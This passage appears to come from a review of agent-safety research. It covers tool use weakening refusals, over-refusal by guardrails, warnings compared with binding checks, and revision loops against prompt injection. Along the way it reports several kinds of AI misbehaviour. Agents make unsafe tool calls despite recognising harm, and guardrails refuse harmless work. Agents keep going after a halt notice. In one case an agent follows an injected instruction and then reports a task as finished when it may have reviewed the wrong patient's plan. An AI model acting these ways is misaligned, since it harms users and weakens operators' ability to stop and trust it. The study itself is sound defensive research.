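| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |

Telling a model that it was an agent had little effect on how often it refused. Making the tools visible lowered the refusal rate in all eight models, and telling them to act lowered it further. The total drop was 39 percentage points on average, of which 16 to 23 came from making the tools visible, depending on the exact instructions.

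After giving the models tools, Rodríguez and colleagues could still identify harmful requests from the models' internal activations. But a request had to register as considerably more harmful than before for the models to refuse it. This suggests that improving an agent's recognition of danger is not enough, because the agent may recognise the danger and act anyway.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap differently. The researchers took only the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat and counted how many led to an unsafe tool call when tools were available. Across five open-weight models, the share ranged from 10% for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3-14B. The tool prompts differed somewhat from the chat versions because they named specific tools, but Rodríguez and colleagues found a gap without changing the requests.

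Command R looked safe partly because it called tools less often, even for harmless requests. It called tools for only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama-3.1-70B. It called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe.

Adding safety reminders to the standing instructions reduced the share of refused requests that still led to unsafe calls in every model, but by very different amounts. Compared with neutral instructions, the share fell from 25% to 3% for Gemma-3-27B but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B. Gupta and colleagues also tried steering the models to restore the internal refusal signal that tools had weakened. In most models, this prevented only a minority of unsafe calls, usually by stopping the model from using a tool at all rather than by making the call safer. Steering strong enough to remove nearly all unsafe calls also suppressed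 harmless tool use or degraded the output.

The best-documented results come from fairly small or old models, but *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found the same problem in every frontier model it tested. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested models that process images as well as text, and found that tool use raised the rate of failed refusals by an average of 5.7 percentage points. The failure rate of Claude Opus 4.6, which refused most reliably without tools, rose from 13.6% to 18.1%. These increases are much smaller than the largest drops in refusal rates among open-weight models, so the size of the gap seems to depend heavily on the model and the test.

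### Over-refusal in agents and their guardrails

Developers can train agents to refuse more malicious tasks, but the agents may then refuse more harmless ones too. Anthropic reports that in cybersecurity tests of its coding agent, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more. However, Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use tasks about as often as other recent Claude models while still helping with harmless and dual-use security work.

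The same trade-off applies to guardrails outside the model. *StepGuard* tested several on AgentHarm, which includes both harmless and malicious tasks, with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the agent each time. The harm score measures how far the agent got with the malicious tasks.

| Guardrail | Harm score, malicious tasks | Harmless tasks completed |
| :- | :- | :- |
| None | 22.8 | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.0 | 67.3% |
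| TS-Guard | 5.4 | 58.4% |
| StepGuard | 3.4 | 52.8% |
| ShieldAgent-THU | 1.3 | 18.7% |

Every reduction in harm also reduced the amount of harmless work completed, and the most protective guardrail prevented most of that work. How much harmless work is lost depends on the kind of task, though. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, the StepGuard guardrail cut the attack success rate from 25.1% to 1.2% without reducing the share of legitimate tasks completed.

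The researchers' analysis of 307 safe cases that StepGuard wrongly labelled unsafe in tests on recorded agent behaviour helps explain the losses. They assigned each case a main cause. In 43.6% of them, the agent had used a sensitive tool for a harmless purpose. In another 25.7%, the agent had met something suspicious and handled it safely. For example, an agent might ignore an instruction to publish a false accusation and publish only verified information. A guardrail that reacts to the accusation in the agent's history could block this correct action. A further 4.9% involved external actions or broad permissions that the user had authorised.

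The guardrail's most common mistake is to react to something associated with danger and overlook what the user wants to do. A chatbot makes a similar mistake when it refuses to explain how to kill a process. For an agent, checking the user's purpose also requires a record of what the user has authorised. A payment tool can be appropriate for paying an invoice but dangerous for sending money to a stranger, so the guardrail can't judge an action by the tool's name alone.

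These percentages describe only the false alarms, so they don't show what share of sensitive actions the guardrail blocked. They also come from one guardrail, and others may fail differently. Still, they suggest that training guardrails on legitimate uses of sensitive tools could help. When the researchers added such examples, the guardrail's F1 score, which accounts for both missed dangers and false alarms, rose from 69.2 to 75.2 on a test based on AgentHarm.

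They also adjusted training to give more weight to whichever class of action, safe or unsafe, the guardrail was judging less accurately. Compared with standard reinforcement learning, this raised the guardrail's accuracy on safe actions from 75.3% to 78.4% and lowered its accuracy on unsafe ones from 88.3% to 86.4%. In live tests on AgentDojo, the agent completed 90.7% of legitimate tasks instead of 85.3%, while the attack success rate rose from 0.9% to 1.2%. On AgentDyn, a harder benchmark for prompt injection, task success rose from 60.0% to 66.7% and attack success from 9.0% to 9.3%. On both benchmarks, task completion rose by more percentage points than attack success, although a developer protecting a payment system might reasonably reject that tradeoff.

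## Warnings addressed to the agent itself

A safeguard can warn an agent that an action looks risky and let it decide whether to proceed, or it can use a binding check, which holds the action back until a revised version passes. For warnings, h in the model of retries becomes the probability that the agent heeds the warning.

The main argument for warning an agent instead of blocking it is that guardrails make mistakes. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) argues that automatic refusals suppress useful answers from chat models when the guard and the model have different alignment objectives, while advice lets the model use its own judgment. Similarly, an agent that knows its user authorised a payment could ignore a false alarm about it. Warning the agent only works if it can tell false alarms from real ones and acts on the real ones.

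### Optional advice and a binding check

Zhao and colleagues compared the two approaches using a predictor, a model that forecasts whether a proposed action will break a safety rule. In the main experiment, the same model served as both agent and predictor. There were three conditions:

- **No prediction:** the agent relies on its own judgment.
- **Optional advice:** the agent can ask for a forecast about a planned action, then keep the action or change it.
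- **Binding check:** the software obtains a forecast for every eligible action, blocks those that look too risky and returns feedback. It checks each revision in the same way.

The office tasks came from a benchmark that Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety*. It has 210 tasks in eight fields, including finance and healthcare. The requests are harmless, but each task limits which tools and records the agent may use and what information it may share. Breaking these limits lowers the safety score, and serious violations lower it more. Both scores in the table run from 0 to 100.

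| Agent model | Safety, no prediction | Safety, advice | Safety, binding check | Completion, no prediction | Completion, advice | Completion, binding check |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

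Advice changed the safety score by −3.4 to +2.6 points, while the binding check raised it for all four models, by 2.7 to 10.1 points. Zhao and colleagues also ran Qwen with two other models as predictors, each with its own baseline. Qwen's three baseline scores, measured without predictions, ranged from 76.8 to 78.8, so some of the smaller differences may be noise. Advice lowered Qwen's safety score with all three predictors, by 3.4 to 5.9 points, so this decline is less likely to be due to chance. The binding check raised the score each time, but by only 2.7 and 3.7 points with the other two predictors.

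The binding check did not always reduce the amount of finished work more than advice did. GPT-5.6-Terra finished less work and was less safe with advice than with the check.

The household tasks came from *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 161 simulated scenarios. An agent might have to wipe a stained plate before putting an apple on it, or turn off a stove after cooking. The table shows how often the agent asked for advice when it could, and the share of all runs in which it completed the task and passed every safety check.

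| Agent model | Runs in which it asked for advice | Safe success, no prediction | Safe success, advice | Safe success, binding check |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 7.1% | 23.0% | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 16.0% | 20.4% | 20.0% | 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.7% | 28.3% | 28.9% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 0.0% | 27.5% | 22.0% | 26.0% |

GPT-5.6-Terra never asked for advice, yet its safe success rate was 5.5 points lower when advice was available. Either the presence of the advice tool affected its behaviour or results vary this much between runs. The only two larger changes in the table came from the binding check, which raised Gemini's rate by 12.6 points and lowered GLM's by 7.1. The household results therefore don't show that a binding check is generally safer.

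The check also used many more tokens. On the office tasks, the average run used about 135,000 tokens without predictions, 288,000 with advice and 850,000 with the binding check, or 6.3 times the baseline. On the household tasks, the check roughly tripled token use.

### Why advice did so little

On the office tasks, agents asked the predictor for advice in only 25% to 47% of runs, whereas the binding check covered every eligible action. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of being able to veto an action with the effect of examining actions more often.

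Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) had already found this reluctance in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, which tested nine models on games, navigation, robot manipulation and visual questions. Some models used an optional simulator in fewer than 1% of cases. In the interactive tasks, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its forecasts were accurate, but most models outside the GPT-5 family still did worse on average when they had access to it. The tasks did not test safety, but the results suggest that inaccurate forecasts are only part of the problem.

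When agents in the office tasks did ask for advice, their next proposal differed from the original 88% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. But the rate of correcting an unsafe action to a safe one was only 20% for Gemini, 17% for GLM, 13% for Qwen and zero for GPT-5.6-Terra. The change and correction rates have different denominators, so they can't be multiplied together, but they do show that counting changed actions would greatly overestimate how much the advice helped. GPT-5.6-Terra's safety score rose by 2.6 points with no recorded corrections, so the advice may not have caused that increase.

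Advice can also give false reassurance. In one office task, an agent prepared a compliance report and asked for a forecast because filing it would be irreversible. The predictor found no personal details in the report and put the risk at zero. The agent filed it, and the benchmark recorded a violation of a different rule, on access to neighbouring cases. The formula for warnings assumes that when the predictor misses a danger, the agent is no worse off than it would be without a safeguard. If an all-clear leads an agent to skip a check it would otherwise have made, the risk is higher than the formula implies.

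Predictors are likely to miss dangerous actions. Most actions are safe, so a predictor can be highly accurate overall and still miss many of the dangerous ones. Zhao and colleagues found that several predictors missed more risks when they had to look beyond the current action.

An agent may also believe a warning and still prefer the risky action. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, examined three open-weight models that sometimes judged an action to be forbidden but still ranked it above the permitted alternatives. The researchers altered the models' internal activations to push this judgment towards "block". At the standard strength, this changed the models' preferences less than 4% as much as altering activations tied directly to the choice of action.

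This experiment measured preferences between listed actions, not what agents then did. It also doesn't rule out that written warnings can work. In one model, Mistral Small 3.2, the preference shifted strongly when an alteration changed the verdict written in the model's context, but hardly at all when the alteration left the written verdict the same.

### Separating the veto from the explanation

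Zhao and colleagues' binding check combines a veto with an explanation. To find out how much the explanation mattered, they changed only the feedback. The table shows the main results for Qwen on the office tasks.

| Condition | Explanation the agent receives | Basis for the veto | Safety | Completion |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| No prediction | None | No veto | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal check | The predictor's reasons | The forecast | 85.1 | 82.4 |
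| Irrelevant explanation | Unrelated text | The forecast | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Inverted prediction | Reversed guidance | The reversed forecast | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Trial run | What happened in a separate copy | The trial run's result | 84.7 | 78.3 |

When the explanation was irrelevant, the software still blocked actions based on the real forecast but gave the agent no useful reason. Qwen kept the whole safety gain, but its completion score fell by 10.5 points. This suggests that the veto accounted for most of the reduction in Qwen's violations, and that the explanation mainly helped Qwen finish the task another way.

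The extra 3.5 points of safety don't show that a useless explanation is better than a good one. Qwen may have scored higher simply because it got less done, since Liu and colleagues found that violations increase with the number of actions an agent takes. Doing less probably also explains Qwen's high safety score with inverted predictions. In that condition, Gemini scored 100 for safety while completing almost nothing (4.7).

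GLM's results were similar to Qwen's, but Gemini's were not. Removing the explanation, damaging it or replacing it with unrelated text lowered both Gemini's safety and completion scores compared with the normal check. Gemini did best when the software tried each action in a separate copy of the environment and used the result as feedback, scoring 82.4 for safety and 89.7 for completion. The trial run also determined whether each action was blocked, so better explanations and better blocking decisions could both have contributed.

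The altered-feedback test has no condition in which the agent automatically receives every forecast but can ignore it. *EviACT* (2026) compared this kind of advice with enforcement on 300 bug-fixing tasks. Both versions ran the same checks, including whether the code would build. One only showed the agent the results, while the other also stopped it from moving on after a failure. The agent solved 72.7% of the tasks with advice and 81.0% with enforcement. The experiment measured working code, not safety, but it shows that a veto can improve results even when the agent always receives the feedback.

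*LEANGUARD* (2026) kept the veto but varied the message sent to the agent. Agents completed 70.9% of tasks with feedback and 68.9% with a bare denial, compared with 72.7% without a guardrail. No blocked calls ran with either message. Other systems use richer feedback to improve safety as well as task completion. *ToolSafe* (2026), for example, returns a guard's analysis to the agent.

### Warnings that name the danger

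A specific, accurate warning can be very effective if the agent receives it without having to ask. Lu and colleagues tested three kinds of reminder in their household scenarios. The mildest was an instruction to consider potential hazards, and a stronger one was an instruction to list the risks and plan around them. The most explicit contained the exact safety conditions the agent had to meet, such as turning the stove off after use.

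| GPT-4o's instructions | Task completed | Task completed safely |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Consider hazards | 81.3% | 33.8% |
| List the risks first | 53.8% | 33.8% |
| Meet these exact conditions | 76.3% | 67.5% |

Asking GPT-4o to list the risks made it complete fewer tasks without increasing the number it completed safely. Across all the models, this reminder raised the share of safety conditions met by an average of 9.3 percentage points and lowered task success by 9.4 points. A reminder that named the safety conditions doubled the share of tasks GPT-4o completed safely and cut its failures to meet those conditions by about three-quarters. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro also completed more tasks safely with this reminder than with either of the other two.

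These are older models, and the explicit reminder came from the benchmark's answer key, so it covered every danger the benchmark would test and raised no false alarms. Its results show what a warning could achieve with perfect detection. The newer agents that Zhao and colleagues tested on the same benchmark rarely asked for advice, so their weak results are little evidence of how they would respond to a warning they hadn't requested.

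General warnings have some effect too. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* placed 12 agents under pressure from a simulated user in 1,072 scenarios, each run with two instructions. One told the agent it was trusted to operate independently. The other prohibited actions outside normal operations and told the agent to pay attention to the risks of its actions. Most agents behaved unsafely less often with the second instruction, but it helped little when the danger came from misleading information or built up over a long task. The experiment had no neutral instruction, so some of the difference may be because the expression of trust made agents less careful.

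Developers can also combine automatic warnings with blocking. In auto mode, Anthropic's Claude Code scans the files, web pages and command output that the agent reads. If something looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the software adds a warning to treat that content as suspect. A separate check can still block the agent's actions, so safety doesn't depend entirely on the agent heeding the warning.

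### A notice at the server door

A server's owner may want to keep agents out even when they have valid credentials. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested whether agents would obey a notice, displayed when they connected, that said automated access was prohibited and asked them to disconnect. The notice used the word "deny", but nothing prevented the agents from continuing. Their task was the harmless one of checking how much disk space was free.

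In the first experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each withdrew in all five trials, and Claude Code withdrew in both of its trials. Without the notice, the two OpenAI models always completed the task. When the instructions included a claim that the owner had authorised the check, GPT-4o proceeded in four of five trials, while the other two agents still withdrew every time.

Proceeding is arguably correct if the claim of permission in the agent's instructions is true, but the agent had no way to verify it. Claude Code gave the server's notice more weight than that claim. This protects against false claims, but it also turns away agents that do have permission.

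Even five withdrawals in five trials are compatible with a true withdrawal rate of about 48%. In a later experiment with 20 trials per model, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always withdrew, while GPT-4o withdrew in 75% of trials and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 55%. Llama 3.3 70B usually failed to connect. A milder notice that allowed access but advised caution had no visible effect, and no agent mentioned it to its operator in 100 trials.

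Warnings worked less well once an agent had started. Munirathinam gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini a routine server inspection and, partway through, told them to halt. Neither model stopped in any of 40 trials. The agents never acknowledged a halt notice that appeared in a command's output, and although they always acknowledged one sent as a separate message, they still finished the inspection. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials even with the notice in the command output.

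The agents had only a few harmless commands left to run, so some may have just been finishing, and they might behave differently if continuing would cause damage. On a simulated task with six models, agents stopped voluntarily in 28 of 120 trials. When the surrounding software ended the loop as soon as the halt notice appeared, all 120 runs stopped. The design guaranteed this, since the agent never got another turn, but it only works for agents running inside software that the operator controls.

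## Denying an action and guiding the agent to revise it

Ending the loop stopped every agent in Munirathinam's simulated task, but an agent can't finish its work if it never gets another turn. A guardrail can instead deny the unsafe action, explain the problem and let the agent propose something else. The agent can then try to finish the job safely, though it might also try another unsafe action.

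### The revision loop

For the report with private names in it, the loop has six steps:

1. The agent proposes a call to the publishing tool, with the draft attached.
2. The guardrail examines the call together with the user's request and the agent's earlier steps.
3. The software holds the call back and sends the agent a message explaining that the draft contains personal details.
4. The agent proposes a different call, such as one that removes the names. Because nothing has run, it starts from the same state as before, as in the desktop guardrail that Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan tested.
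5. The guardrail checks the new call in the same way.
6. If the guardrail keeps rejecting the agent's proposals, the software stops at a fixed limit.

The message in the third step can vary in detail. In an example from *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), a system called FORGE blocks an email and tells the agent that the email would leak sensitive data under the influence of untrusted input, and that it should not write to external addresses. The message doesn't suggest an alternative, so the agent has to find its own. TS-Guard, the guardrail in *ToolSafe*, returns a short analysis, a rating of how harmful the action is, and separate judgments on whether the user's request is malicious and whether someone is attacking the agent. The software then adds a general suggestion to try safer tools.

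TRIAD, the system in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, uses a guardrail called Tri-Guard that chooses between three decisions:

```
at each step, up to the step limit:
    the agent proposes an action
    repeat up to 3 times:
        the guardrail returns a decision and its reasons
        PROCEED: run the action and go to the next step
        REFUSE:  the agent explains why it can't comply; the task ends
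        UPDATE:  the agent revises the action, using the reasons
    if there is still no PROCEED, the task ends and the action doesn't run
```

REFUSE is for requests that are harmful in themselves and is effectively an abort with an explanation. UPDATE is for legitimate tasks that have gone wrong, for example because the agent is following a planted instruction. Tri-Guard can then suggest a specific alternative. The limit of three checks covers the original action and two revisions.

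Few revisions reach the limit. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), a benchmark that attacks agents in fields such as finance and medicine, Tri-Guard's first decision was UPDATE at 1,885 of 12,075 steps. The next check settled 93.4% of those cases and the one after that settled another 4.1%, which left 2.5% at the limit. The loop is usually short, but a settled case could end in either PROCEED or REFUSE, so these figures don't measure how often the revised action was good.

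Once an action runs, TRIAD removes the rejected proposals and the guardrail's feedback from the agent's history. This keeps the prompt short, but an instruction planted in an earlier tool result stays in the history without the guardrail's explanation. The agent could therefore try to follow the same instruction at a later step, and the guardrail would have to catch it again.

Checking and revising also take time. With Qwen3-32B as the agent, TRIAD raised the average time per step from 1.9 to 7.0 seconds, and the slowest step took 27.5 seconds. In *ToolSafe*, feedback increased the agent's input by 36% for GPT-4o and 89% for Qwen2.5-14B. But the agents took fewer steps because they spent less time on the attacker's goals.

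### Aborting or giving feedback with the same guardrail

*ToolSafe* offers the cleanest comparison of an abort with a denial that gives guidance, because it used TS-Guard for both. One version ended the run as soon as TS-Guard flagged an action, while the other returned TS-Guard's feedback and let the agent continue. The researchers tested both versions on AgentDojo and on two forms of ASB, with the attacker's instruction either attached to the user's request (direct injection) or placed in a tool's output (indirect injection).

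| Agent and test | Attack success: no guardrail | Abort | Feedback | Tasks completed: no guardrail | Abort | Feedback |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 56.16% | 0.95% | 1.16% | 26.9% | 20.8% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o, ASB direct | 82.25% | 5.50% | 6.76% | 12.5% | 2.8% | 18.9% |
| GPT-4o, ASB indirect | 80.00% | 5.50% | 6.19% | 48.0% | 46.6% | 49.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, AgentDojo | 17.59% | 1.05% | 1.79% | 42.6% | 36.5% | 42.7% |
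| Qwen2.5-14B, ASB direct | 95.25% | 5.75% | 7.25% | 18.8% | 4.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ASB indirect | 86.50% | 6.50% | 7.00% | 52.3% | 50.0% | 58.1% |

Aborting was slightly safer than giving feedback in every case, by 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points. The same was true on AgentHarm's malicious requests, where GPT-4o's harm score was 4.3 with an abort and 6.0 with feedback, and Qwen's was 6.6 with an abort and 6.8 with feedback. None of the differences is large, but aborting was safer in all eight comparisons, as one would expect if an extra turn occasionally allows an unsafe action.

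The differences in completed work are mostly much larger. Compared with aborting, feedback doubled the share of AgentDojo tasks that GPT-4o completed, and raised it well above the level without a guardrail. Attacks also harm the user's task, because an agent that follows a planted instruction may never return to it. On AgentDojo, GPT-4o averaged 6.4 steps per task without a guardrail and 3.8 with feedback.

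The comparison is flawed because only the abort version filtered the agent's inputs for injected instructions. It ran inside LlamaFirewall, an open-source guardrail system that includes such a filter. The filter may therefore account for some of the abort version's small safety advantage and some of its lost tasks. This matters most for direct injection, where a filter could reject the user's whole request before the agent starts work.

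The benefit also depended on TS-Guard. When the researchers put another guardrail, ShieldAgent-THU, in the same feedback loop, attacks on GPT-4o in AgentDojo succeeded almost as rarely, 1.35% of the time. But the agent completed only 24.9% of its tasks, fewer than with no guardrail. On recorded AgentDojo runs, ShieldAgent-THU caught 97% of unsafe actions but classified only 61% of all actions correctly, so it must have raised many false alarms. When a false alarm steers an agent away from a correct action, the task becomes harder to finish.

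A revised action can also pass the check without being right. In an example that *ToolSafe* presents as a success, a user asks an agent to review the treatment plan of an unnamed patient with a chronic illness. A planted instruction tells the agent to share another patient's cancer diagnosis. After the guardrail blocks this, the agent returns to the review but looks up the patient whose number appeared in the planted instruction. The diagnosis stays private, but the agent may have reviewed the wrong person's plan, and it reports the review as finished.

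### How much detail the agent needs

*ToolSafe* also varied the message while keeping the guardrail the same. Under indirect injection, attacks on Qwen2.5-14B succeeded 26.0% of the time when the agent received only a safety rating and 7.0% when it received the full feedback. The agent completed 52.5% of tasks with the rating and 58.1% with full feedback. On AgentHarm's malicious requests, it refused 79.5% of the time with the rating and 95.5% with full feedback.

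Retries could explain why a message has such a large effect on safety. Without a guardrail, 86.5% of these attacks succeeded, compared with 6.5% when TS-Guard aborted the run, so TS-Guard missed roughly 7.5% of unsafe proposals. Under the model of retries, an agent that saw only a rating would have to try something unsafe again after about 80% of denials to reach an attack success rate of 26.0%. An agent that received full feedback would have to do so after about 8% of denials to match its observed rate. These estimates of q are rough because the researchers did not count repeated attempts and the model assumes that the guardrail is equally likely to miss each one.

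Two other experiments found that detailed feedback reduced repeated attempts but had little effect on safety. *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail in which a language model answers set questions about each proposed call, such as whether the user's request justifies the call's arguments. Fixed rules then turn the answers into a decision. The researchers reran 70 attacked tasks in which the guardrail had denied a call, using three kinds of message and MiniMax-M2.7 as the agent.

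| Message after a denial | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Runs with a denial that had at least one more |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Reason or required next step | 42 of 70 | 0 of 70 | 56% |
| "Tool call denied" only | 37 of 70 | 0 of 70 | 70% |
| No message | 35 of 70 | 2 of 70 | 77% |

With only 70 tasks, a difference of five or seven completed tasks could be due to chance. Repeated denials fell as the message became more informative, which is consistent with agents repeating themselves partly because they don't know what went wrong.

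*LEANGUARD* found the same pattern on a larger scale in customer-service tasks with no attacker. Its guardrail checks each call against formal rules, such as requiring that the customer has confirmed an exchange. Five Qwen models made 983 blocked calls when the guardrail only denied the call, and 719 when it also named the broken rule and gave a hint. The share of denied actions that the agents later carried out after meeting the missing requirement rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. Overall task success rose only slightly, and the rise was not statistically significant. This may be partly because many of the denied actions should never have been carried out.

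The type of guardrail may explain why the message mattered so much more for safety in *ToolSafe*. A fixed rule gives the same answer however often the agent repeats a forbidden call, unless the circumstances change. TS-Guard is a language model that evaluates each call afresh, with a longer history each time, and it may eventually let an unsafe call through. A message that persuades the agent to give up the unsafe goal therefore also protects against the guardrail's mistakes. Even with a language model as the guardrail, the effect of the message probably varies by agent, since Zhao and colleagues found that an irrelevant explanation made Qwen3.5-27B complete less work but did not make it less safe.

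### A guardrail trained to guide

Most guardrails learn to detect danger but not to explain how an agent can continue its task. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* introduces Tri-Guard, a guardrail trained to do both. The researchers collected 5,288 agent tasks and ran agents on them to produce examples of harmless work, legitimate tasks hijacked by injected instructions, and harmful requests. GPT-5.4 then wrote feedback for each example, covering the user's intent, the agent's reasoning, the proposed action, how well the action matched the request, and any security concern. The researchers discarded feedback that ended in the wrong decision and used the rest to fine-tune Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small open-weight model.

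They tested TRIAD on ASB with four agents: Qwen3-32B, Kimi-2.5, Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5.1. The table shows results averaged over the four agents and both forms of injection. In the second row, the original Qwen3.5-9B, with no extra training, replaces Tri-Guard.

| Guardrail | Attack success | Tasks completed | Refusals |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| None | 74.5% | 28.5% | 5.3% |
| Untrained Qwen3.5-9B in TRIAD | 5.5% | 26.4% | 56.9% |
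| Tri-Guard in TRIAD | 10.4% | 68.6% | 20.4% |

The second and third rows are the most useful comparison because the two guardrails share the same base model, choice of decisions and loop. The untrained model stopped more attacks but refused more than half the tasks, and the agents completed slightly fewer tasks than with no guardrail. Training more than doubled the number of completed tasks but also nearly doubled the number of successful attacks.

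In one example, a user asks for an aerodynamic test of an aircraft design, and an injected instruction tells the agent to use an unrelated tool on the aircraft's payload. Both guardrails, the untrained model and Tri-Guard, recognise the injection and block the call. The untrained model chooses REFUSE, which ends the task, while Tri-Guard chooses UPDATE and points the agent to the simulation and analysis tools, which the agent uses to complete the test.

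The trade-off was largest for GPT-5.1 under direct injection. With TS-Guard in TRIAD's loop, the agent completed 8.2% of tasks and attacks succeeded 8.4% of the time. Replacing TS-Guard with Tri-Guard raised task completion to 72.4% and attack success to 17.4%. Tri-Guard still greatly improved on having no guardrail, where the agent completed 36.3% of tasks and attacks succeeded 71.9% of the time. With Tri-Guard, attacks succeeded 11.0% of the time for one wording of the attacker's instruction and 23.8% for the other.

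This swap changed more than the quality of the guidance, because the two guardrails also have different base models and training data. TS-Guard also doesn't choose between UPDATE and REFUSE, so TRIAD passed on its feedback with a general message that left the agent to decide whether to refuse or revise. GPT-5.1 refused 43.3% of the tasks with TS-Guard and 7.5% with Tri-Guard.

TRIAD's ablations, which change one part of the system at a time, suggest that the loop achieves little without a suitable guardrail. The researchers tested five existing guardrails in the loop, with Qwen3-32B as the agent. Of these, gpt-oss-safeguard-20B allowed the agent to complete the most tasks, at 24.7% under indirect injection and 0.9% under direct injection. With Tri-Guard, the agent completed 61.6% and 60.8%.

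Turning on reasoning mode did not make the untrained guardrail better at distinguishing harmful tasks from harmless ones. Refusals of harmless AgentHarm tasks rose from 36.9% to 42.6%, while refusals of harmful ones rose only from 97.7% to 98.3%. The researchers left reasoning off in Tri-Guard.

When there was no attack, agents completed nearly as many of ASB's 51 ordinary tasks with Tri-Guard as without a guardrail. Although Tri-Guard was trained to avoid over-refusal, it still caused substantial over-refusal on AgentHarm's harmless tasks, because they resemble harmful ones. The four agents refused an average of 1.6% of these tasks without a guardrail and 15.6% with Tri-Guard.

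None of TRIAD's ablations keeps Tri-Guard's decisions but removes its explanations, and none replaces its UPDATE decisions with aborts. The results therefore don't show how much of the benefit comes from the written guidance and how much from better decisions about when to continue. *ToolSafe* is more informative on that point, even though its agents are older.

### Why ToolSafe completed so little in TRIAD's tests

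ToolSafe did much worse in TRIAD's tests than in its own paper. In its own paper, ToolSafe's agents completed 19% to 30% of ASB tasks under direct injection and 49% to 58% under indirect injection. In TRIAD's tests, they completed 2% to 7% and 10% to 16%, respectively. If the lower figures reflect the method itself, they weaken the case for feedback.

Some of the difference may come from a harder test. TRIAD counted an ASB task as complete only if the agent used all the required tools, usually at least two, in the right order. The injected text also told the agent to use only the attacker's tool. But both conditions also applied to agents without a guardrail, and Kimi-2.5 without one still completed 57.7% of tasks under indirect injection. With ToolSafe, it completed 10.1%.

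A more likely cause is the way ToolSafe's agents call tools. They write each call as plain text in a set format, and a program searches the text for it. Many newer models learn to make calls through a structured interface instead. GPT-5.1 broke the text format so often that most of its calls never ran, and TRIAD omits that result. The other agents may have had a milder form of this problem.

Results on AgentHarm's harmless tasks support this explanation. The table shows the agents' scores, from 0 to 100, on the tasks they didn't refuse. TS-Guard is the guardrail in the second and third columns.

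| Agent | No guardrail | TS-Guard in ToolSafe | TS-Guard in TRIAD |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Qwen3-32B | 87.0 | 64.7 | 79.7 |
| Kimi-2.5 | 92.1 | 64.6 | 89.7 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 86.1 | 59.1 | 83.0 |

The same guardrail, TS-Guard, had a much smaller downside in TRIAD's loop, which uses structured calls. Little of the difference can come from TS-Guard's detection. The call format may explain only part of it, because the loops also phrase their feedback differently.

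The instructions to the agents differed too. TRIAD told agents to take at least two steps, and its feedback listed the tools they had already used and suggested trying others. That advice closely matches ASB's rule for counting a task as complete. ToolSafe's published prompt told agents to stop once they had an answer. TRIAD's experiments limited ASB runs to five steps. Revisions in TRIAD did not count towards this limit, but a blocked call in ToolSafe probably did, because its feedback replaces the tool's result.

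TS-Guard also has weaknesses. When TS-Guard ran in TRIAD's loop under indirect injection, Qwen3-32B refused 94.6% of tasks and completed 0.6%, fewer than it completed in ToolSafe's loop. TRIAD's comparison is therefore reasonable evidence that TS-Guard's feedback works badly with some agents, but weak evidence about how ToolSafe's method would perform if someone adapted it to newer models. ToolSafe's own comparison of aborting with giving feedback avoids most of these problems, because both versions used the same agents and text format.

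### When the guardrail misses most unsafe calls

Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026), in *RAIL Guard*, tested revision in a setting where the guardrail caught far less. They gave 400 scenarios to four models (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash). The scenarios involved payments, health records, email, files and databases, and system administration, and three annotators had agreed in advance on which were unsafe.

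| Safeguard | Unsafe calls that ran | p-value, compared with no guardrail |
| :- | :- | :- |
| None | 10.6% | – |
| Check on the agent's text only | 8.1% | 0.060 |
| Check on each proposed call | 7.7% | 0.027 |
| Check on each call, with revision | 7.1% | 0.007 |

Adding revision to the check on proposed calls reduced the unsafe rate by 0.6 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.614). The published percentages and p-values are consistent with about 1,000 runs in each condition, which would make the difference only about six runs. According to the abstract, checking calls before they run reduced unsafe calls by 33%, but that figure includes revision, and checking alone reduced them by 27%.

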